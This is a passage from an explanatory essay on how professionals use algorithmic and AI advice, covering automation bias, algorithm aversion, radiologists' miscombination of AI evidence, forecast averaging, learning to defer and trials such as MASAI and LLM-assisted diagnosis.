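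In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed errors from relying too much on automation to how people with several tasks divide their attention: they give less to the task a machine seems to be handling. The review concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices and to teams as well as individuals, and that practice doesn't cure it. But competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). This suggests that it also matters how hard the advice is to check.

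Checking also takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a score contains a serious error for one patient in 200 and that a full check takes five minutes. Staff would spend nearly 17 hours on checks for every error they found. That may well be worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but a doctor with six people waiting has little reason to expect an error in the next patient's score. If the hospital buys a better score with one error in 2,000, the time per error rises to nearly 170 hours. Each improvement in the score therefore gives the doctor less reason to check it.

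### How often wrong advice misleads professionals

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on a standard scale of suspicion, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

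| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience offered some protection, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial of advice from a language model, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Other physicians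 marked the answers without knowing who had received which version.

The physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% and the others averaged 84.9%, a 14-point gap after statistical adjustment. The two groups' recommendations differed in only three cases, so the gap in those cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect was probably even larger for those who read the flawed advice.

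However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, and the good advice given to the comparison group may have raised its scores. A physician who misdiagnosed a case with flawed advice adds to the 14-point difference even if he would have misdiagnosed it alone. The trial is good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it can't show how much worse they do with wrong advice than with none.

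Zwaan and colleagues have raised a different objection, that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already found evidence for this. They gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Human experts had written all of the advice, and some of it was deliberately inaccurate. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under both labels. The radiologists in the study rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but inaccurate advice still made their diagnoses worse.

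So the effect in Pakistan may not be a bias about automation. That doesn't make the patient any better off, but the source of the advice still matters to a hospital trying to prevent the errors. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by the researchers who ran the X-ray experiment, points out that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, but designers can change how an AI system presents its advice.

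The experiments with planted errors also had far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept from a working system. In the lung trial, where the AI's errors were not planted, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports 5,264 readings with AI. Compared with the same pathologists' readings without it, 477 (9.1%) changed from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) from right to wrong. Only 12 of the 32 met the study's definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The other 20 probably changed because pathologists sometimes read the same sample differently the second time, which must also explain some of the 477.

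Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In about 7% of the AI-assisted cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The experts still did better overall with the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved closer to the AI's estimate.

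Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers divided by. The 7% and the 0.6% are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right, while Dratsch and colleagues' figures cover only cases with wrong advice. The overall loss from wrong advice is roughly

share of cases with wrong advice × fall in accuracy when the advice is wrong.

The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment lost about 37 points when the suggestion was wrong. If a real system were wrong in 2% of cases and radiologists reacted the same way, they would lose about 0.7 points overall, close to the lung trial's 0.6%. They might do worse, though, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. A hospital also needs to know which patients are in the 2%, because the loss could be small on average but large for patients with a rare disease.

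### People who reject good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the opposite error in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). People made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They had also seen it make errors, and people lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar errors.

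In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers let people adjust the model's forecasts, which made them much more willing to use it. It made little difference whether they could change a forecast by a lot or only slightly. An employer could therefore allow only small adjustments and keep most of the model's accuracy. But this limit also prevents the large correction needed in a broken-leg case, when a person knows a decisive fact that is missing from the model.

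In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people for an estimate, showed them advice, and let them revise their estimate. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts were the exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

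Researchers usually measure this movement by the weight of advice, for which Rosbach and colleagues give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is zero if she ignores it and one if she adopts it completely. Suppose a doctor first puts the risk of the man with chest pain at 8% and then sees the score of 12%. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which would take her to 9.2%. That is below the 10% threshold, so he would go home. In a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk, the average weight was 0.54, which would take her to just under 10.2%, and he would stay. Moving about halfway is generally sensible when the advice is independent of the person's first estimate and roughly as accurate.

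Differences in design help explain why the two sets of experiments seem to conflict. Dietvorst's participants had often seen the algorithm fail and had to choose between it and themselves, while Logg's hadn't seen it fail and could blend its estimate with their own. A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't require attention to what is unique about someone. Otherwise, they prefer a person. This would explain why someone might welcome a program that detects card fraud but distrust one that diagnoses her illness. These findings are about preferences, though, and preferring a human doctor is a mistake only if the algorithm would have been at least as accurate for that patient.

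The same caution applies to professionals who reject advice. Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found that cardiologists rejected the output of an AI tool for heart imaging at a high and uneven rate. The cardiologists said that the tool couldn't take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. If they were right, many of their rejections made sensible use of that information.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested how well five cardiologists identified a dangerously narrowed heart valve on ultrasound scans, with and without AI. One was relatively inaccurate without AI and hardly changed with it, even in deciding which patients to refer. The AUC of the other four rose from 0.866 to 0.894 with AI. But the researchers excluded the fifth only after seeing the results, so the gain for a typical group of cardiologists is probably smaller.

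Experts may also treat the same recommendation differently because of its label. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos. Education experts reviewed identical student work with identical recommended grades, but some were told that an AI had suggested the grades and others that a human grader had. When a grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if the label was AI, and the resulting gap was 22% larger. Parker does not say how large the gap was in marks or which group's final grades were fairer, so it is hard to tell whether the experts used the advice well. They may have discounted the grades labelled as AI too much or deferred too much to those labelled as human.

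### Underweighting the advice and counting it twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that persuading radiologists to trust good advice more would not be enough, because ignoring it was not their only mistake. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, drawn from a set of 324. Each worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

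The AI system, CheXpert, gave a probability for each abnormality from the X-ray alone. Its developers trained it on 224,316 X-rays. The main analysis covers two broad abnormalities, one of the lungs and one of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues used three versions of the experiment because each had a weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once, which avoids any effect of memory but doesn't show how a radiologist's view of a given patient changes with AI. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The results were similar in all three.

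Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest radiologists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history, gave it an average probability above 50%. This standard is reasonable, but if the AI detected an abnormality that all five had missed, the detection would be scored as an error. The findings held under several other definitions.

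The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average it did not make them more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because its benefits and harms cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and when they had been unsure. They got worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI.

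Someone who combined evidence correctly would not get worse in this way, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They described each radiologist's final estimate with an equation:

log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without AI.

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction changes the odds. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would give the AI's evidence (*b*) and her own (*d*) a weight of 1 each, and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what she already knew. In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

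That version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray. It fit better than two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap, scoring 3.25 against their 32.22 and 29.27 on a statistic where lower is better.

Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves towards the right answer but stops short, so her estimate still improves. But if she also double-counts the evidence that she and the AI share, she can move in the wrong direction.

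Two invented patients show how the mistakes combine. Suppose 10% of all patients have the abnormality, and that *d* is 1 to keep the sums simple:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's estimate without AI | 40% | 30% |
| AI's prediction | 30% | 2% |
| Share of such patients who have the abnormality | 35% | 10% |
| Radiologist's estimate with AI, if *b* is 0.26 | 49% | 22% |
| The same, if *b* is 1 | 72% | 7% |

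With patient A, the radiologist makes the same mistake as the doctor who counted a blood result twice. The AI's prediction of 30% should lower her estimate to 35%, but she treats it as a second warning because it is three times the usual rate. If the prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 3.9. She gives it little weight, so she multiplies them by only 1.4 and ends up at 49%. With patient B, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction but stops at 22%, when it should be 10%.

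If her hospital persuaded her to give the AI full weight but she kept double counting, her estimate for patient B would be 7%, which is nearly right. But her estimate for patient A would rise to 72%, more than twice the correct figure. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help some patients and harm others.

The weight of advice would also mislead anyone trying to diagnose her mistake. For patient A, it is about −0.9, because her estimate moved away from the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues describe a negative weight as a sign of distrust, but this radiologist treated the AI's prediction as evidence and misunderstood what it added.

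Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability could explain the results. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They would not have done this if they had been reluctant to rule anything out and had always reported the higher of the two probabilities, their own and the AI's.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and could not read a clinical history. A newer system that read both the X-ray and the history would leave radiologists with less information that the AI lacks and more shared information to double count. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI.

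### What reduces these errors and what has failed

General training about AI has not been enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists read about CheXpert's accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% of them had used AI at work before. Neither experiment compared trained people with untrained ones, so training may still have helped somewhat. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt tested more specific training in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, so a second reader at a hospital may not catch what the first one missed if both rely on the same algorithm's output.

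Explanations of an algorithm's advice have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomized study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases using a systematically biased AI model. The model made them less accurate, and explanations of its predictions did not fully make up for this. A doctor outside the study told MDedge that the explanations made no significant difference to the drop in accuracy. But in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when the advice was labeled as AI advice and came with explanatory marks on the image. That experiment used only correct advice, so it shows that explanations can help people accept good advice but did not test whether they help people reject bad advice.

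Showing people an algorithm's confidence hasn't solved the problem either. CheXpert's probabilities showed radiologists how uncertain its predictions were, but the radiologists did worse specifically when the predictions were uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from confidence displays across many experiments.

A more direct warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians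 who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, because the same physicians received both parts. The traffic light also showed which recommendations were suspect, so it did more than remind physicians to be careful. Other language models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer. They may be much worse at spotting ChatGPT's own errors, because misleading notes could lead all the models to make the same error. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. Before using such a system, a hospital should test it on errors that its language model made without a researcher inserting them.

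Forming a view before seeing the advice makes people less deferential. In a study described by Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the invented joint table, only the algorithm was right in 170 cases and only the person in 70. If answering first made the person ten percentage points less likely to accept advice she disagreed with, whether it was right or wrong, she would avoid 7 errors but make 17 new ones. Answering first would help only if it reduced her acceptance of wrong advice much more than her acceptance of right advice.

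Holding people accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. In another simulated-flight experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Money had less effect in Agarwal and colleagues' study, where radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy responded to the AI in much the same way as the others.

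The law may instead encourage doctors to follow the algorithm. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Skitka's participants were held accountable for their errors, but these doctors could be held accountable for disagreeing with the AI. If the score for the man with chest pain were low and his doctor suspected it was too low, she would be legally safe keeping him in. But if the score were high because of his kidney disease, she would have a legal reason to keep him in even if she was confident he could go home.

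## Choosing how to divide the work

Training, explanations and warnings correct only some of the mistakes people make with an algorithm's advice. A hospital can avoid others by changing what it asks the doctor to do. For the man with chest pain, the doctor could give a rating that the hospital uses to calculate the score, or make her own estimate for the hospital to average with the score. The hospital could also use the score alone to decide most cases and send her only the kinds of case in which she does better than the score.

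### The person rates and the formula combines

Meehl classified methods of prediction by how they combine the facts. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer also classified them by how someone had collected the facts, and by whether one method received the other's prediction. This gave eight methods:

| Facts available | A person combines them | A formula combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and observations | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
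| Tests and records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both kinds | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| Both kinds, plus the other method's prediction | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

In Sawyer's terms, a doctor who sees a score and then decides is doing clinical synthesis. A score that includes her rating of the patient's pain is a mechanical composite, and an average of her estimate and the score is a mechanical synthesis.

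Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that formulas generally combined facts better than people did, however the facts were collected. The mechanical composite, in which a formula combines human observations with mechanically collected data, did particularly well. He concluded that clinicians could contribute most by turning their observations into ratings for a formula to combine. Most of the studies compared only some of the eight methods of collecting and combining data, so his ranking of the methods is less certain than the general pattern. Kuncel and colleagues also conclude from his review and a later one that people collect information well but are worse at combining it.

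Some employers run assessment centres, where trained observers watch job applicants do exercises and rate them on several dimensions. Scores from a formula that combined these ratings correlated 0.45 with later performance, compared with 0.37 for the observers' overall ratings. The two figures come from different meta-analyses, so differences between the underlying studies may explain part of the gap.

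Emergency departments already use a score of this kind for chest pain. In the HEART score, the doctor gives the patient's story 0, 1 or 2 points for how much it sounds like a heart problem. The heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood marker contribute up to two points each. Recht points out that Meehl's case for formulas requires facts in a form a machine can read. The doctor's rating puts a clinical impression into that form.

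A structured interview does the same for hiring. In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman, then a psychologist in the Israeli army, redesigned the interview it used to assign recruits to jobs, as he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit and forming a general impression, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before starting on the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly.

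The interviewers disliked working so mechanically, so Kahneman also let them close their eyes at the end and give the recruit an overall score. To his surprise, that score predicted performance as well as the sum of the six separate ratings. An overall judgment may therefore be useful if the interviewer makes it after the separate ratings, and a formula can include it as one more rating.

This arrangement suits a hospital whose doctors notice something useful in most patients that no machine records, such as how typical the pain is. It fails if they choose their ratings to get the total they want. If a patient is one point short of the total needed to stay, a doctor who wants to keep him can raise her rating of his story from 1 to 2. The hospital can prevent this by hiding the total until she has entered her rating.

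An interviewer who likes a candidate may also mark him up on all six traits, and the formula then counts the same general impression six times. Scoring one trait at a time limits this but probably doesn't eliminate it. A formula with five inputs can't account for a blocked artery that another hospital found last week, so the doctor still needs a way to override the formula.

### Averaging two estimates

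If a person can make a complete prediction of her own, the institution can average it with the algorithm's. Averaging works best for quantities, because the average of two well-calibrated probabilities can still give the wrong yes-or-no answer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm and a ward manager each predict how many emergency patients will need a bed tomorrow. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of *a* = 10 patients, and the manager's have a spread of *b* = 14. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors and *w* the weight on the algorithm. The errors of the combined prediction then have a spread of

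√(*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*b*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*),

which is smallest when

*w* = (*b*² − *rab*) ÷ (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*).

If the correlation is 0.3, *rab* is 42 and the best weight on the algorithm is 154 ÷ 212, or 0.73. On a day when the algorithm predicts 100 patients and the manager predicts 120, the hospital should plan for about 105. How much it gains from the manager depends heavily on the correlation:

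| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the algorithm | Spread with the best weights | Spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 (algorithm alone) | 10.0 | 11.4 |

The manager should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below *a* ÷ *b*, which is 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71. Equal weighting is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if the correlation is below about 0.37.

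At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the manager a weight of −0.17. The two share most of their errors, and hers are larger, so when she predicts more patients than the algorithm, the algorithm is probably too high as well. In theory, the hospital could correct for this by moving the algorithm's prediction away from hers. But that would reduce the spread only from 10 to 9.9, and a small mistake about the correlation would erase the gain. The hospital would do better to use the algorithm alone and give the manager other work.

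The hospital needs a record of both sets of predictions to find the best weights. A short record gives unreliable weights, for the same reason that regression can do worse than equal weights in a small sample. *Combining Forecasts* recommends starting with equal weights and changing them only when one has good knowledge of which method should be more accurate. In 30 comparisons, equally weighted combinations reduced errors by an average of 12.5%, ranging from 3% to 24%.

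That reduction is relative to a typical single forecast, which is easier to beat than the best one. In the ward example, with a correlation of 0.3, weighting the two forecasts equally gives a spread 19% smaller than the average of the manager's and the algorithm's spreads, but less than 3% smaller than the algorithm's alone.

Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch made equal weighting well known in a 1990 paper subtitled *50% Model + 50% Manager*. They studied five business forecasting problems, which involved catalogue clothing sales and the use of discount coupons. In all five, combining a statistical model with managers' forecasts beat using either one alone. With fitted weights, the combination's R² was on average about 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two. For a company that can't work out the weights, they suggested weighting the two equally as a simple rule.

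Equal weights are best when the model and the manager have equal spreads, whatever the correlation. They're also a cautious choice for a company that doesn't know which is better. But they fail when one is much worse than the other. If the ward manager's spread were 20, equal weights would give a spread of 12.4 at a correlation of 0.3, and the hospital would do better using the model alone.

Averaging handles broken-leg cases badly. If the equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema and the sociologist, who knows about the broken leg, says 5%, the average is 47.5%. The broken leg should have settled the matter, but averaging gives the sociologist's estimate only half the weight.

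The manager can also manipulate the result. If she believes 120 patients will come and knows the algorithm predicts 100, she can report 140 to make the average 120. The hospital should therefore record her estimate before she sees the algorithm's. This also stops her from copying the algorithm's errors, which would make their errors more correlated.

### Sending each case to one or the other

Averaging takes up a person's time in every case. Under deferral, she works only on the cases that the institution sends her, so the rule for choosing them matters a great deal. The simplest rule sends her the cases in which the algorithm is least confident, but she may find the same cases hard. These invented figures show what can happen:

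| Patients | Number | Algorithm right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 700 | 95% | 85% |
| Blurred scan | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| Unusual medical history | 100 | 65% | 90% |

The algorithm alone judges 850 patients correctly, and the doctor alone judges 785 correctly. Suppose she has time for 100 of them. If the hospital sends her 100 patients with blurred scans, where the algorithm is least reliable, the number judged correctly falls to 840. If it sends her the 100 with unusual histories instead, the number rises to 875.

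David Madras and colleagues, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), proposed training a system to take account of the person as well as the algorithm. They called this learning to defer. In its simplest form, the system passes on a case when

chance that the person is right − cost of her time > chance that the algorithm is right.

Madras and colleagues argued that a system trained this way can also account for a person's biases by deciding the kinds of cases she tends to judge unfairly, rather than passing them to her.

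The training requires past cases with both the person's decision and the true outcome. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a widely used method that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. In effect, it adds "pass this on" to the algorithm's list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "pass this on" whenever the expert was right about that case. Because the algorithm learns to predict and to defer at the same time, it can specialise in the cases it will keep.

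A bail court would find this training data hard to collect because it can't observe how the defendants it detains would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. A hospital might collect the data more easily, but it would learn a rule fitted to particular doctors. If those doctors were replaced, the rule might send the wrong patients to the new ones.

Deferral also wastes information when the person and the algorithm each have part of the answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example that can be put in medical terms. There are four possible diseases. A scan narrows them to two, and the patient's history narrows them to a different two, so that only one disease fits both. The algorithm has only the scan and the doctor has only the history, so each must guess between two diseases and is right half the time. A rule that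 uses the scan to decide whether the algorithm or the doctor makes the diagnosis is also right only half the time, while anyone with both the scan and the history would always be right.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose asking the doctor for what she knows instead of for her decision. Their method saves her time by using a standard formula alone for most patients. For the rest, she supplies her fact and a second formula combines it with the scan, which makes the method a mechanical composite. If she can answer questions about only 10% of patients, the best rule is to ask about the 10% for whom her answer is expected to reduce the error most. In their experiments, this did better than deferral when experts could supply richer information than a prediction.

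Another problem is that deferral changes the mix of cases a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When set to pass 10% of all X-rays to a doctor, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test X-rays as in the training set, they would make up 12% to 15% of the X-rays the doctor saw, instead of 3%. In other data, when Pesenti and colleagues removed most examples of one class from a training set, that class sometimes made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

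They then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some people had an even split, while others had nine of one kind for every one of the other. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half their images were smooth, but only 62% when nine-tenths were. Across all images, average accuracy was 75% for people with an even split and about 65% for the others.

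Earlier research on airport screening and mammography found that people miss rare targets, but here they did worse on the common kind of image. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix, became uneasy after giving the same answer many times in a row, and switched when they should not have. The evidence for that explanation is only exploratory, and the participants were not experts and got no feedback. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor will be as accurate on the deferred cases as she was on an ordinary mix. It should at least tell her what mix to expect and test her accuracy on a similar mix before relying on the rule.

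Deferral is most attractive when experts are scarce and someone can identify in advance the cases they judge better than the algorithm does. It also avoids the mistake of the radiologists who counted the AI's evidence twice, as long as the doctor doesn't see the algorithm's predictions for the cases she receives.

### Shortening the list of options

When there are many possible actions, an algorithm can rule out the bad ones and leave the final choice to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people in a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn, an AI gave every possible move a score between 0 and 1. Players could choose only moves scoring within a set distance of the best one, apart from small random adjustments. A distance of zero left them practically no choice, while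 a distance of one allowed any move.

Straitouri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best distance by trying different values and focusing on those that worked well. People given the shortlists did about 30% better than people who played without help, and just over 2% better than the AI alone. This is complementarity, although the lead over the AI was small and the fire was simulated.

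The players didn't have to decide when to trust the AI, because they couldn't choose a move it had ruled out. This prevents good overrides as well as bad ones. A doctor choosing among twenty treatments would need a way to restore one the AI had ruled out if she knew the patient had responded well to it before.

For a decision with two options, such as release or detention, a shortlist is the same as deferral. If the list has one option, the algorithm decides, and if it has both, the judge decides.

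### Giving risky cases a second reader

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an algorithm could choose which ones needed two readers. The algorithm gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The algorithm also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the decisions.

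Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to two readers without AI. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

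| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If every mammogram got at least one reading, that is an average of 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so about one woman in eight had a second reader.

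The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement led to at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one. The ratio of the new rate to the old was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just within that limit. The true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts (82 against 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

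The larger share of cancers found at screening is also harder to interpret than it looks, because

share found = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all of the additional cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and finding them earlier may help those women. Some may never have caused any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Chance may also have contributed. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early plausibly helped, but only longer follow-up can show how much.

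The trial can't separate the effects of the algorithm's two jobs. The marks on the images might have produced all of the additional detections, while having one reader for the other mammograms did nothing or even did some harm. The trial also had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI or the algorithm worked alone. MASAI therefore supports replacing two readers with this arrangement, but it doesn't show that the algorithm and the radiologists together beat the algorithm alone.

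A risk score is also only a rough guide to where a second reader is useful. Some mammograms score 10 because the cancer is obvious, and the first radiologist would have caught it anyway. A second reading is most useful when it is likely to change the decision, as it might be with a faint mark that scored 7. A programme could estimate that likelihood from its own records of double reading and use it to assign readers.

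This arrangement suits services with many similar cases and too few specialists. Its weakness is that it can miss a cancer the algorithm scores low, because only one radiologist will review the case, and she may review it less carefully if she knows the score.

### Giving advice to the person who decides

Many institutions will still prefer to show a professional the algorithm's answer and let her decide, for legal reasons or because she has met the patient. Two trials of language models suggest that the details of this arrangement can affect how well it works.

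In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on written cases. The median was 76% for physicians using GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. Physicians in the GPT-4 group used it through an ordinary chat window, and nearly a third of the 50 physicians in the trial had never used generative AI before.

In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring scheme with a customised version of GPT-4. The 70 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. In one group, the AI gave its analysis before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first, pasted the case and her answer into the system, and could revise her answer after seeing the AI's analysis. The system then listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

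| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but neither beat the AI. This is expected with written cases, because the physician has no facts that the AI lacks.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI, so part of their gain could come from looking at the case a second time. The trial had no group that took a second look without AI. This problem doesn't apply to the physicians who saw the AI first, since they answered only once.

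Everett and colleagues credit the customised system for the improvement over the 2024 trial, in which access to GPT-4 had barely helped. This is plausible, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, so greater familiarity might also explain part of the improvement. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to the customised system or the ordinary chat window.

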